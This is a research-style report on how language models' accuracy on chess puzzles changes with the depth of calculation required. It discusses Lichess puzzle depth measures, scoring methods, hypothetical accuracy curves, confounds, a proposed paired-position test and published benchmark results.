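# How Language Models' Chess Accuracy Changes with the Calculation a Position Requires

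## How chess puzzles measure calculation depth

A chess puzzle asks the solver to find the one continuation that wins, or at least gains a decisive advantage, for the side to move. Websites offer millions of these puzzles to human players, and researchers also use them to test large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. A program can check the answers, and researchers can sort the puzzles by the length of the forced winning sequence. They can then test, at least in principle, whether a model's accuracy falls as that sequence gets longer, and whether any such fall shows the model's look-ahead horizon, the number of plies beyond which future moves no longer influence its choice.

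A ply is one move by one player, so a White move and Black's answer make two plies. Checkmate ends the game when a king is under attack and no legal move saves it. A mate in N is a position where the side to move can force checkmate in N of its own moves. That takes 2N−1 plies, because the opponent makes N−1 moves in between. A sequence is forced when checks, captures or threats leave the opponent no reply that avoids the result. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides from a position.

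### A mate in three, worked through

Language models usually receive a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, a single line of text. Here is one:

`r1b1k1nr/p2p1ppp/n2B4/1p1NPN1P/6P1/3P1Q2/P1P1K3/q5b1 w kq - 2 21`

The first block describes the board row by row from Black's side, with uppercase letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The other fields give, in order, the side to move (w), the remaining castling rights, the square for a possible en passant capture, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

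The position comes from the Immortal Game, which Adolf Anderssen won against Lionel Kieseritzky in London in 1851. White is down two rooks and a bishop but can force checkmate in three moves. In the notation below, N is a knight, B a bishop, Q a queen and K a king; x marks a capture, + a check and # checkmate.

| Ply | Move | Why the line holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nxg7+ | No black piece can take the knight, and White's other knight and bishop cover the king's squares e7 and f8 |
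| 2 | Kd8 | This is Black's only legal move |
| 3 | Qf6+ | The king has no free square, so Black must take the queen or block the check |
| 4 | Nxf6 or Ne7 | These are the only two legal moves |
| 5 | Be7# after Nxf6; Qxe7# after Ne7 | White's knights guard c7, e7 and e8, and Black's own pieces fill c8 and d7 |

To justify the first move, a solver needs only one good White move at each turn but must have an answer to *every* Black reply. Here that means foreseeing the king's move to d8, then both of the knight's moves, and a mate against each. After four plies of the main line, White has also given up the queen, and a solver who stopped there and counted pieces would reject the first move. Mate comes on the fifth ply, so the required depth, meaning how far ahead a solver must look to know that the right move is right, is five plies.

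Choosing the move is much easier than justifying it. Nxg7+ is the only capture White has on the board, and it gives check. A player with the habit of trying captures and checks first would play it without calculating anything, and would meet the real difficulty one move later, when White has to offer the queen. (The position would make a poor test item for another reason: a language model trained on chess writing has very probably met these moves many times.)

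### Three measures of required depth

Puzzle collections do not record required depth itself. Researchers use one of three stand-ins for it.

Solution length is the number of moves the solver must find, not counting the opponent's replies. Lichess, the chess site whose public puzzle database supplies nearly all the tests, already sorts its puzzles by this measure, and the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* add up to about 5.8 million. Roughly half have a two-move solution and a quarter have three moves. Only 8% have four moves or more, which the site labels "very long". A curve of accuracy against solution length therefore has plenty of data for short solutions but much less for long ones, where a limit on look-ahead would be most interesting.

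Mate distance is the N in "mate in N". For a puzzle that ends in checkmate, it equals the solution length. Its advantage is that checkmate is a definite endpoint. The solution to a puzzle that wins material ends where the compilers' software classified the gain as secure, which is less clear-cut. The drawback of mate distance is that fewer than a third of Lichess puzzles end in mate.

The third measure uses a chess engine, a program that searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. The engine depth label is the shallowest search depth at which the engine picks the puzzle's answer. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) computed this label for 10,000 Lichess puzzles with Stockfish, a leading engine. They tested image and video models, which draw a move on a picture of the board, so this report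 uses their accuracy figures only as a comparison with language models. The depth labels, however, do not depend on which model is tested. Stockfish first chose the answer at depth 1 on 7,748 puzzles, at depths 2 to 5 on 1,783 and at depths 6 to 30 on 462. It never chose the answer on the remaining seven.

Of the same 10,000 puzzles, 9,141 have solutions of at least two solver moves. The engine therefore answers at least 6,889 multi-move puzzles, more than two thirds of the set, at its shallowest setting.

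Long lines often start with an obvious move, which is part of the explanation. Puzzle 00O37 in the copy of the Lichess database on Hugging Face (a site for sharing datasets and models) has a two-move solution. White's bishop takes a knight, a pawn takes the bishop, and White's queen takes a black bishop that it could not reach until White's bishop moved. White needs the second capture to come out ahead in material, but any player would at least consider the first.

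The rest of the explanation is that Stockfish can search more than one ply at depth 1. If it stopped after one ply, it would count every captured piece as a gain and miss the recapture. It therefore follows captures until the position is quiet, then scores the result with a neural network trained on deeper searches. Razlighi and colleagues tested a true one-ply rule, which plays a mate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check. It found only 42.3% of the answers that Stockfish found at depth 1. Puzzles labeled 1 therefore include some that need no calculation and others that need a fair amount, which Stockfish either does without counting it toward the depth or replaces with what its network learned in training. The label also records the depth at which the engine first picks the right move, even if it has not calculated the line that justifies it. In the Anderssen position,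 it might prefer Nxg7+ at depth 1 only because the move wins a pawn and gives check.

Razlighi and colleagues show a puzzle in which White could take an undefended rook with the queen. In the solution, White instead offers the queen on f7, offers it again on f8, and mates on the third move. The solution is as long as the one in the Anderssen position, but here the tempting capture is wrong. Puzzles with solutions of the same length can require very different amounts of foresight at the first move, and an average over all puzzles of one length combines these different cases.

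Puzzle rating is sometimes used as a fourth measure, but it should not be, because it is a difficulty score computed from human attempts. Lichess' *new puzzles are here* explains that the site treats each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle, in which the winner takes rating points from the loser. The rating therefore reflects everything that makes people go wrong, including unusual piece placements and moves that look ugly. Puzzle 00O14, a mate in two, is rated 1033, while the two-move capture puzzle above is rated 1300. Ratings do tend to rise with length, which makes the effect of length harder to isolate. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) took all its one- and two-move puzzles from ratings below 2000 and all its longer ones from 2000 upwards, so the effects of length and rating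 cannot be separated in that benchmark.

None of these numbers depends on the move number, although "depth" can also refer to how far a game has run. The FEN of the Anderssen position ends in 21 because White is about to play the twenty-first move; the mate is still three moves away. A high move number can make a task harder only when the model gets just the list of moves played and has to work out where the pieces now stand. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 3,500 chess questions, separately tests this ability to keep track of past moves by giving models a starting position and up to 15 moves and asking for the resulting board.

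The Lichess database stores each puzzle's position one ply early, before the opponent's mistake, and lists that mistake as the first move. Counting every move in the list therefore makes the solution one ply too long.

### Tactical and positional play

Everything so far concerns tactics, which are short, concrete sequences, usually of checks, captures and threats, that win material or give mate. Positional play aims for advantages that help slowly or indirectly, such as a safer king, better pawns or more active pieces. A five-ply line can rarely prove that a positional move is correct.

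ChessQA tests tactics and position judgment separately. In the tactics questions, the model must find the best move in a puzzle. In the judgment questions, it must choose the engine's evaluation of a position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), from several options. Wen and colleagues exclude positions with a forced mate from the judgment questions. Because the judgment questions don't require a move, a gap between the two scores could come from the question format as much as from the chess skill being tested.

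*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) makes a closer comparison by using the same task on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 general positions from human games. A general position may be quiet or may contain a tactic that the players missed.

### Scoring a solution

First-move accuracy is the share of puzzles whose first move the model gets right. ChessQA scores its tactics puzzles this way and includes only those with a principal variation of under six plies, or at most three solver moves. The measure suits the question about foresight well because the whole line is still ahead when the model chooses the first move. However, as the Anderssen position shows, a model can find that move without calculating the line that makes it work.

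Whole-line accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the model gets every solver move right. Lichess applies the same rule to people. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a platform where language models play each other and solve puzzles, applies it strictly and fails the model for any departure from the recorded moves. Whole-line accuracy gives no credit for a lucky first move if the model gets a later one wrong. But each extra move is another chance for error, so the score can drop on longer puzzles even if the model's ability to look ahead is unchanged.

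*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of language models trained on chess, reports both whole-line accuracy and position-wide accuracy. Position-wide accuracy is the share of solver positions, pooled from all puzzles, that a model answers correctly. A mate in three adds three positions to that pool, and the last is a mate in one. Position-wide accuracy is therefore the least informative of the three measures about depth unless it is broken down by move.

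Exact matching can mark a good move wrong. In the Anderssen position, if Black blocks with Ne7, White can mate by capturing with either the queen or the bishop, but exact matching would accept only one of these moves. *Generalization or Memorization?* avoids this problem by accepting any move that turns a mate in N into a mate in N−1. On Lichess puzzles, the choice between the two scoring methods makes little difference. Razlighi and colleagues searched for other legal moves about as good as the recorded one and found them in 0.2% of first positions and 0.7% of later ones.

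### Asking for the line

How the tester asks for the line affects the measurement more than how strictly the tester marks it. Liu and colleagues ask for one move at a time, showing the model the current board and then, after it answers, the board with the opponent's reply played. A mate in three is thus split into three queries, a mate in three, a mate in two and a mate in one, and only the first requires looking five plies ahead. The model never has to predict the opponent's replies in writing or keep track of a board it has not been shown. If the tester continues after a wrong answer, the next board also shows the move the model missed.

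The alternative is to ask for the full line at once. The model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* writes out a principal variation from the starting position. It is scored on its no-mistake rate, which is the share of predicted lines without a single mistake, and on a first-move version of that rate, which allows comparison with models that need to see the board again at every step. This is a more demanding test of foresight, but it also requires the model to track the position accurately without seeing the updated board.

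On identical boards, the video model of Razlighi and colleagues, again included only for comparison, found the next move 52.5% of the time when it was shown the actual position afresh, but 41.2% of the time when it carried on from a continuation it had already generated. Accuracy curves from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable.

What a puzzle score can mean also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs its network once for each. One such run is called a forward pass. If the model has to answer with a move immediately, any calculation of later plies must fit inside that fixed amount of computation. The same holds for a searchless network, which picks a move without a program that tries out continuations. Written reasoning removes this limit because each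 new token can draw on the text already written. The model can name a candidate move, write down the reply, identify that the queen hangs, and try another move before it answers.

ChessArena controls whether a model reasons in writing before it moves. Its Bullet mode requires an immediate move and rejects any output that contains thinking, while its Standard mode requires written reasoning first. For other tests, readers often have to infer whether the model reasoned first from the length of its output. In the tests by Lesort and colleagues, that length ranged from about a dozen tokens per position for some models to more than 8,000 for another. A model that writes 8,000 tokens can examine many lines one after another, so its accuracy on a mate in three is weak evidence of how many plies ahead it can calculate in a single forward pass.

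## What each explanation predicts for the accuracy curve

Accuracy can fall as puzzles get longer even when a model looks equally far ahead in all of them. Arithmetic on hypothetical models shows which kinds of decline would suggest a look-ahead horizon.

Let a(k) be the chance that a model finds the right move when k solver moves remain, including the one it is about to play. A puzzle with an N-move solution has all N moves remaining at the start, so first-move accuracy is a(N). Whole-line accuracy, W(N), also depends on the testing procedure. Suppose the tester shows the current board before each move, as Liu and colleagues do in ChessArena. Suppose too that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one move makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Then the chances multiply:

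W(N) = a(1) × a(2) × … × a(N)

### Three worked curves

The constant-skill model finds the right move 80% of the time, however many moves remain. The sharp-horizon model looks two solver moves (three plies) ahead. It finds the right move 95% of the time within that range and 30% of the time beyond it, where it guesses.

The tracking-error model always picks the right move according to its internal representation of the board. But it must write the full line from the starting position, and at each ply there is a 3% chance that this representation becomes wrong. A line of N solver moves takes 2N−1 plies, so the model's whole-line accuracy is 0.97^(2N−1).

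| Accuracy (%) by solution length N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant skill, first move | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Constant skill, whole line | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
| Sharp horizon, first move | 95 | 95 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sharp horizon, whole line | 95 | 90 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| Tracking error, first move | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Tracking error, whole line | 97 | 91 | 86 | 81 | 76 |

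The constant-skill model's whole-line score falls by more than half as depth increases from one move to five, although depth doesn't affect its accuracy on any single move. Only first-move accuracy clearly distinguishes it from the sharp-horizon model. That accuracy stays at 80% in the constant-skill model but drops by 65 points between two moves and three in the sharp-horizon model.

The video model of Razlighi and colleagues, included here only for comparison, came close to the constant-skill pattern. It solved 25.8% of three-move puzzles and 12.3% of longer ones, while its first-move accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 57.4% and 57.1%.

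*Generalization or Memorization?* uses position-wide accuracy, which would make the step look more gradual. This measure averages a(1) to a(N), so the sharp-horizon model would score 95% at two moves, 73% at three and still 56% at five, because every long puzzle ends with two positions that the model usually gets right.

If a benchmark reports only whole-line accuracy, dividing each score by the one before it should give a(N), since W(N)/W(N−1) = a(N). The constant-skill model predicts 0.8 every time, while the sharp-horizon model predicts 0.95 and then 0.3. This method works only if errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. The image model of Razlighi and colleagues, included for comparison, solved 38.3% of whole puzzles, compared with the 33.1% expected if its errors were independent.

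When errors cluster in certain puzzles, dividing each whole-line score by the previous one can be badly misleading. Imagine a model that finds every move in half of the puzzles and 60% of the moves in the other half. Its first-move accuracy is 80% at every length. Its whole-line scores for lines of one to five moves are 80, 68, 61, 56 and 54%. The successive ratios rise from 0.85 to 0.95 because the solved puzzles are increasingly the easy ones, but the rise makes it look as though the model plays better with more moves to go. First-move accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that errors are independent.

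The formula also assumes that difficulty depends only on how many moves remain. A benchmark can check this by comparing the first move of three-move puzzles with the third move of five-move puzzles, since three moves remain in both. It can also compare moves within one puzzle, which keeps the puzzle's rating fixed. Lesort and colleagues found that models often solve the last move most accurately, most clearly in five-move puzzles, and they attribute this to the greater uncertainty at the start of a line. That fits an a(k) that falls with k, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the last move is easy to spot because it tends to give mate or win material.

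### Losing track of the board

The tracking-error model's whole-line curve falls smoothly, with no horizon. Each extra solver move adds two plies and multiplies the score by 0.97², or about 0.94. A constant-skill model with a(k) = 0.94 would produce a curve of the same shape, so a tester cannot distinguish the two from the whole-line score alone. The tester can distinguish them by showing the board afresh before each solver move. The tracking-error model then no longer has to track the opponent's replies, and only its own N moves carry the 3% risk. Its score rises to 0.97^N, which at five moves is 86% instead of 76%, while the constant-skill model's score does not change.

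*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* reports a no-mistake rate for first moves and another for full lines. Dividing the full-line rate by the first-move rate gives the share of sound first moves that the model follows with a sound line. A low share would show that the model often makes mistakes after the first move, but the cause could as easily be bad calculation as losing track of a piece.

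A constant 3% is also too simple an assumption, because some steps may be harder than others. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long multi-step reasoning, identifies particular hard steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle with red and blue checkers in a line. At these steps, one model drops a checker from a long run of identical ones and another model adds one. A chess move that splits or joins a run of empty squares, and so changes the digits in the FEN, might cause similar errors. One hard ply would then cause a sudden drop in the curve for a single puzzle, which could look like a horizon. The average over many puzzles would still be smooth if the hard plies were in different places.

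### The floor beyond the horizon

The 30% in the sharp-horizon model is the accuracy of guessing, which can be fairly high in chess. On the puzzles of Razlighi and colleagues, a random legal move is right about 5% of the time. Their one-ply rule, based on mate, capture or check, finds 38.0% of all first moves and 20.6% of those with an engine depth label of 6 or more. A model could therefore score well above chance on deep puzzles without looking ahead.

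*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) shows such a floor outside chess. It tests language models on planning a proof, controlling both the look-ahead needed and the number of branches, B. Accuracy drops sharply as the look-ahead grows, but with two or four branches it stays above zero. The paper warns against treating this remaining accuracy as evidence of reasoning. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy while writing fewer than ten tokens on average. The paper hypothesizes that it guessed more often than the other models, since guessing gives an accuracy of 1/B.

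An accuracy curve that levels off well above zero is not enough to show that a model calculates long lines to the end. The test must also measure the accuracy that rules can reach by choosing moves on appearance alone.

### Branching and effort

The number of plies is a poor measure of how much work a search needs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a study of searchless networks, puts the average at roughly 30 legal moves per position. Trying every move for both sides in a mate in N therefore requires checking about 30^(2N−1) lines. *Research Re* (2024) uses a branching factor of about 35 and estimates that a program searching without shortcuts at a million positions a second would reach only five or six plies under tournament time limits.

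Checks reduce the number of lines to calculate because they leave the opponent few replies. If the solver considers four checks at each turn and the opponent has three legal replies to each, there are 4^N × 3^(N−1) lines, where N is the number of moves the solver makes.

| Mate in | Plies | Lines if every move is tried | Lines if every solver move is a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
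| 2 | 3 | 27,000 | 48 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 million | 576 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 billion | 6,912 |
| 5 | 9 | 20 trillion | 82,944 |

By this count, a mate in four made up entirely of checks takes less work than a mate in two that starts with a quiet move. The Anderssen position takes even less work once the solver has the right moves in mind, because there are only two lines to verify.

No language model tries every move, and learned habits rule out most candidates before any calculation starts. But the number of possible lines still matters for what "horizon" means. A searcher limited to 10,000 lines can look four moves ahead when all its moves are checks, but only one move ahead when it has to consider every legal move. Because its effort is fixed, its horizon in plies changes from position to position.

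### Why averages blur a sharp horizon

Let h be the longest solution, counted in solver moves, whose first move a model can justify in a given kind of position. Give the model 95% accuracy when the solution fits within h and 30% when it does not. First-move accuracy averaged over many positions is then

A(N) = 0.30 + 0.65 × (share of positions with h ≥ N)

If h is 2 everywhere, the curve has the step shown in the first table. If h is spread evenly over the values 2 to 6, the curve runs 95, 95, 82, 69 and 56%. Every position still has a sharp limit, but the average falls gradually.

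A model with an h of 2 in every position can show the same decline if some long puzzles start with a move that needs no calculation, which it finds 95% of the time. If such moves start 80% of three-move puzzles, 60% of four-move puzzles and 40% of five-move puzzles, first-move accuracy is again 95, 95, 82, 69 and 56% for puzzles of one to five moves. The two models have identical curves, even though this one never looks more than two moves ahead and the other can look six moves ahead in some positions.

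These shares are invented, but real puzzles pose the same problem. Stockfish answers most multi-move puzzles correctly at its shallowest setting, so any curve of accuracy against solution length averages these puzzles with ones that need deeper search. Averaging tends to smooth out steps, so a sharp step in measured first-move accuracy would be informative if other causes could be excluded. A smooth decline would tell us less because it is compatible with almost any explanation.

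### Confounds

Several things change along with solution length and can bend the curve on their own.

**Rating.** Long puzzles are usually harder for people for reasons beyond their length. In the data for Razlighi and colleagues' comparison models, puzzles with an engine depth label of 6 or more have a mean rating of 2232, against 1649 for the rest. The video model's first-move accuracy is about 23 percentage points lower on these deep puzzles, but the gap shrinks to 2.4 points when puzzles are compared within rating bands. For the image model, it shrinks from about 25 points to 8.3. This does not settle how much of the gap is due to depth. Matching on rating can remove a bias, but it can also hide some of the effect of depth, because depth is part of what makes a puzzle hard for people. At the same rating, deep puzzles tend to be easier in other ways than shallow ones.

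**Natural-looking first moves.** Accuracy can fall because the correct first move is less often an obvious one, even if the model's look-ahead doesn't change. The one-ply rule finds 42.3% of answers at engine depth label 1, 23.4% at labels 2 and 3, and 24.1% at labels 10 to 30. A model that relied on a similar rule would show an early drop in accuracy and then a plateau.

**The number of acceptable moves.** Finding the only good move among 30 is harder than finding any one of five good moves. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) counts a move as unique when its winning chances exceed those of the next-best move by at least 0.5. By this test, 95% of Lichess puzzles have a unique solution, but only 4% of positions from ordinary games do. The number of acceptable moves therefore matters little when comparing one Lichess puzzle with another, except on final moves where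 several mates may work. It matters much more when comparing puzzles with ordinary positions.

**Illegal and unreadable answers.** Lesort and colleagues listed the legal moves in every prompt, yet the models that write text still gave illegal answers at rates from 0.2% to 9.0%, though some of these may have been formatting errors. If 9% of answers failed independently at every move, whole-line accuracy on five-move puzzles could not exceed about 62%, even if all the other answers were correct. If a model also writes more on deeper puzzles and an output limit cuts it off, the missing answers will be concentrated among the deepest puzzles.

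**Familiar positions.** If standard short mates have more near-copies in a model's training data than long combinations do, accuracy will fall with solution length because memory helps less. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle test of Ruoss and colleagues also appear in their training data, but near-copies are a bigger problem than exact repeats. Razlighi and colleagues answered each test puzzle by copying the move from the nearest training position. The copied move was right 52.9% of the time when at most four squares differed, and 8.7% when 13 to 16 did.

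Lesort and colleagues have only 80 test puzzles at each length from three to five moves, with about 20 in each rating band. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points with 80 puzzles and 22 points with 20. The constant-skill model's whole-line score falls by 10 points between three moves and four, and an 80% chance of detecting that drop would require roughly 370 puzzles at each length. Repeated runs do not solve this problem. The best model in that benchmark scored 55.4% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs, but all three runs used the same puzzles, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much the score would vary with a new set.

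### A test that isolates look-ahead

Most of these problems would be smaller if the test used puzzles in which shallow calculation gives the wrong answer. Feng and colleagues built a filter for such positions, though their aim was to generate creative puzzles. They run Stockfish at increasing depths and record the depth at which it finds the final solution, called the critical depth. Their score depends mostly on critical depth, and solutions that capture material lose points. In a sample of one million Lichess puzzles, 2.1% were both unique and counter-intuitive by this standard. At the same rate, the full database would contain about 120,000 such puzzles.

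A test of look-ahead could build on this filter as follows.

1. Choose puzzles with one acceptable move at each turn and a decoy, meaning a different first move that a shallow search prefers and a deep search rejects.
2. Record the ply at which the solution pays off and the ply at which the decoy fails. If the opponent refutes the decoy at once, a model may reject it and arrive at the solution by elimination, without seeing how the solution works. Only puzzles in which both facts lie deep require deep foresight.
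3. Make a twin of each position by moving or removing one piece, so that the decoy becomes right and the old solution wrong. The consequences of the change should appear only at the recorded depth.
4. Match the groups of different depth on rating, number of legal moves, number of available checks, the type of move that solves the puzzle, and distance from known positions. The twins themselves have no human rating, so the rating match has to use the originals.
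5. Ask for the first move only, and count illegal answers separately. Run the test once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning.

The score is the share of pairs in which the model gets both positions right. A model that cannot calculate far enough to distinguish the twins will play the same move in both, which is right in one and wrong in the other. However well it judges positions without calculating, it scores 50% on single positions and zero on pairs. Scoring pairs therefore removes the guessing floor that made the earlier curves hard to read. The sharp-horizon model would get about 90% of pairs within its horizon (0.95²) and none beyond it, while the constant-skill model would get about 64% at every depth.

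Written reasoning needs a separate run because a model may write out a long line that doesn't influence its move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), language models wrote out deep continuations, but a statistical model that ignored the deeper positions predicted their moves better than one that used the whole tree. The twins measure what changes the move, regardless of what the model writes.

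Razlighi and colleagues have already used parts of this design. They removed one piece from a puzzle or shifted it to a neighboring square, then used a deep Stockfish search to identify boards where a different move had become clearly best and boards where the original move still was, which served as controls. One of the models they tested was Qwen3-8B, a language model that received each board as FEN text after training on a million puzzles. It correctly kept its original move on 90.5% of the control boards, but it also kept that move on 65.6% of the boards where another move had become best, and found the new best move on only 18.2% of them. This suggests that the model relies heavily on the general look of a position. The results do not locate a horizon, because the study did not sort the changes by how many plies ahead they took effect. In one of the paper's examples, an added bishop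 turns a mate in three into a mate in one, which a model can notice with hardly any foresight.

The same paper supplies the missing control over distance in an experiment with video models on mazes, which is another comparison from outside language models. Each maze has two mirror-image corridors, and a single wall at some distance down one of them determines the correct direction. Every maze has a twin with the wall in the other corridor, so a model that overlooks the wall scores 50%. A model trained only on first moves scored 99.4% with the wall one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three, and it was at chance from five cells onward. Accuracy therefore does show a sharp horizon when every item in the test requires the same foresight.

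The horizon also moved with training. After eight times as many training steps on the same task, the same kind of model solved every test maze, including those with the wall twelve cells away. If a similar test found a limit in a chess-playing language model, that limit might also reflect the amount of training, so finding it would not show that the network's design caused it.

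## Accuracy by puzzle length and mate distance

The direct tests of general-purpose language models are much simpler than the paired design. They use ordinary puzzles, and few of the tests include many long ones. Accuracy differs widely between models and falls steeply on hard puzzles, but it is unclear from these tests how much of the fall is due to the depth of calculation required.

### Puzzles of one to five moves

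Lesort and colleagues built their benchmark to study prompt optimization, in which software searches for a better prompt without changing the model. The scores below come from the baseline prompt, which contains the FEN, the side to move, a list of legal moves and an instruction to choose one move. Each position in which the solver is to move is a separate query with the correct board, so an early mistake cannot affect later answers.

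| Model | Output tokens per position | Whole-line accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 944 | 55.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 8,227 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8 |

Five of the eight models produced 12 to 15 tokens per position, about enough for one move in the required format. They didn't write out any calculation, so any look-ahead had to happen within the few forward passes that produced the move. The three models that wrote more also scored highest, but they differ from the others in many ways, so the table can't show how much the writing helped. Muse Spark wrote more than five times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and got nearly the same score. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored slightly higher than both, reaching 33.9%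 with an optimized prompt that was mostly example positions and their answers.

The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, may have had too few tokens to calculate with. It averaged 944 tokens under a cap of 1,024. Lesort and colleagues chose the caps to avoid cutting answers short, and only 0.2% of this model's answers were illegal or unreadable, so it nearly always reached a move. But an average so close to the cap suggests it could not have spent much longer on a five-move puzzle than on a one-move puzzle.

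### How much of the fall comes from rating

The test has 319 puzzles of one or two moves and 240 of three to five, so a model that solved every short puzzle and no long one would score 57.1%, more than any model in the table. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 55.4% is therefore little evidence of how well it handles long solutions. If it solved 80% of the short puzzles, it solved about 23% of the long ones, but if it solved 90% of the short puzzles, it solved only about 9% of the long ones.

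The long puzzles, all rated 2000 or higher, have an average rating of roughly 2400, compared with 1200 for the short ones. Lesort and colleagues estimate the effect of rating within each group using odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Among the short puzzles, every 200 extra rating points multiply the odds of a solution by 0.72. If that trend continued above 2000, the 1,200-point gap between the groups would multiply the odds by 0.72⁶, or about 0.14. A model that solved half of the short puzzles would solve about 12% of the long ones, even if the number of moves made no difference.

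Rating has a stronger effect among the long puzzles, where 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving by 0.45. Whole-line scoring can produce most of this difference, so it doesn't by itself show that models cope worse with difficulty when lines are long. If a model finds each move of a four-move puzzle half the time, multiplying its odds on every move by the same 0.72 lowers its chance per move from 50% to 42%. Its chance of finding all four moves falls from 6.3% to 3.1%, which multiplies the odds for the whole puzzle by 0.48.

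Lesort and colleagues divided the puzzles into two groups, one with puzzles of one or two moves and the other with puzzles of three to five. Within each group, they spread every length evenly over the rating range, so accuracy can be compared fairly across those lengths. Between the groups, length overlaps with rating, which prevents a fair comparison of two-move and three-move puzzles. The sharp-horizon model in the earlier example would fail at that step from two moves to three.

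### Why the last move is often the easiest

Lesort and colleagues break accuracy down by puzzle length and by move for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B, the highest scorers among the models that prompt optimization significantly improved. All three answered in about 14 tokens, so they wrote out no calculation. The breakdown leaves out Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, which had the most opportunity to follow a long line of moves.

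These models often find the last move of a puzzle most reliably. Lesort and colleagues attribute this to the shorter line that remains, but the reason may instead be that finishing moves are easy to spot without looking more than one ply ahead.

Accuracy on the moves between the first and the last would help show whether the model does better at the end because less of the line remains to calculate or because finishing moves are easy. A steady rise from the first move to the last would suggest that the shorter remaining line helps. If accuracy stayed low for four moves and jumped on the fifth, easy finishing moves would be the likelier cause, although a model that could calculate only one move ahead would produce the same pattern.

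Comparing the last move of a five-move puzzle with a one-move puzzle can mislead, even though both leave one move to find, because a rating applies to the whole puzzle. People fail a puzzle at its hardest move, so a puzzle rated 2500 can end with a mate that any club player would see. The last moves of hard puzzles may therefore be easier than one-move puzzles with far lower ratings.

Whole-line accuracy can reveal little about accuracy at individual moves. The optimized prompts improved the three models' accuracy at most moves of the long puzzles, but the models solved few more of these puzzles in full. This is expected from the product formula, because a model that improved from 40% to 45% on every move would solve 1.8% of five-move puzzles instead of 1.0%. The improvement was also uneven, and Qwen3.8 27B got worse at the first move of two-move puzzles and the third move of four-move puzzles.

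For the long puzzles only, those of three to five moves, an appendix reports a less strict measure called regret. Regret is the difference between Stockfish's evaluation of the best move and its evaluation of the move the model played. Across the positions in these puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a median regret of 30 centipawns, less than a third of a pawn. Muse Spark's median was 830, nearly the value of a queen, and Flash Lite's was 1,059. The medians for Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-4o Mini were about 100,000, which normally means the model missed a forced mate or allowed one.

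Nearly every position in a Lichess puzzle has only one good move, so a median of 30 suggests that Gemini 3.5 Flash found the recorded move, or one about as good, in at least half of these positions. That is a strong result for puzzles with an average rating of about 2400, but it is compatible with very different rates of solving whole puzzles. A model that was right in exactly half of the positions would solve about 7% of the long puzzles if its errors were independent. It could solve as many as 58% if its correct answers covered all the three-move puzzles and most of the four-move ones. The median also combines first moves with last ones, so most of the good answers could have come late in the solutions.

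### Mate in one and mate in two

Scoring only the first move keeps errors from compounding over a longer puzzle. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, report first-move accuracy for 20 tactical themes, including mate in one and mate in two. They gave each model the FEN, a list of the pieces and their squares, and a list of the legal moves, and turned on reasoning mode for the models that had one. C1-4B in the table below is their own small model, trained on chess explanations.

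| Model | Average output tokens, all puzzles | Mate in one (%) | Mate in two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12,193 | 96 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,182 | 84 | 84 |
| C1-4B | 178 | 64 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6,418 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-5-chat | 925 | 44 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9,668 | 40 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,227 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3,393 | 16 | 40 |

The two strongest models did equally well at both distances, and three of the others did better on mate in two. Across the 17 existing models in the comparison, average accuracy was 28% on mate in one and 29% on mate in two, which is two plies longer.

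Each theme has only 25 puzzles, so one puzzle changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points. GPT-5-chat's 20-point advantage on mate in two amounts to five puzzles, which could be due to chance. Averaging over 17 models does not remove this uncertainty, because all of them answered the same 50 puzzles, and a few unusually easy mates in two would raise every model's score. A moderate effect of mate distance could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

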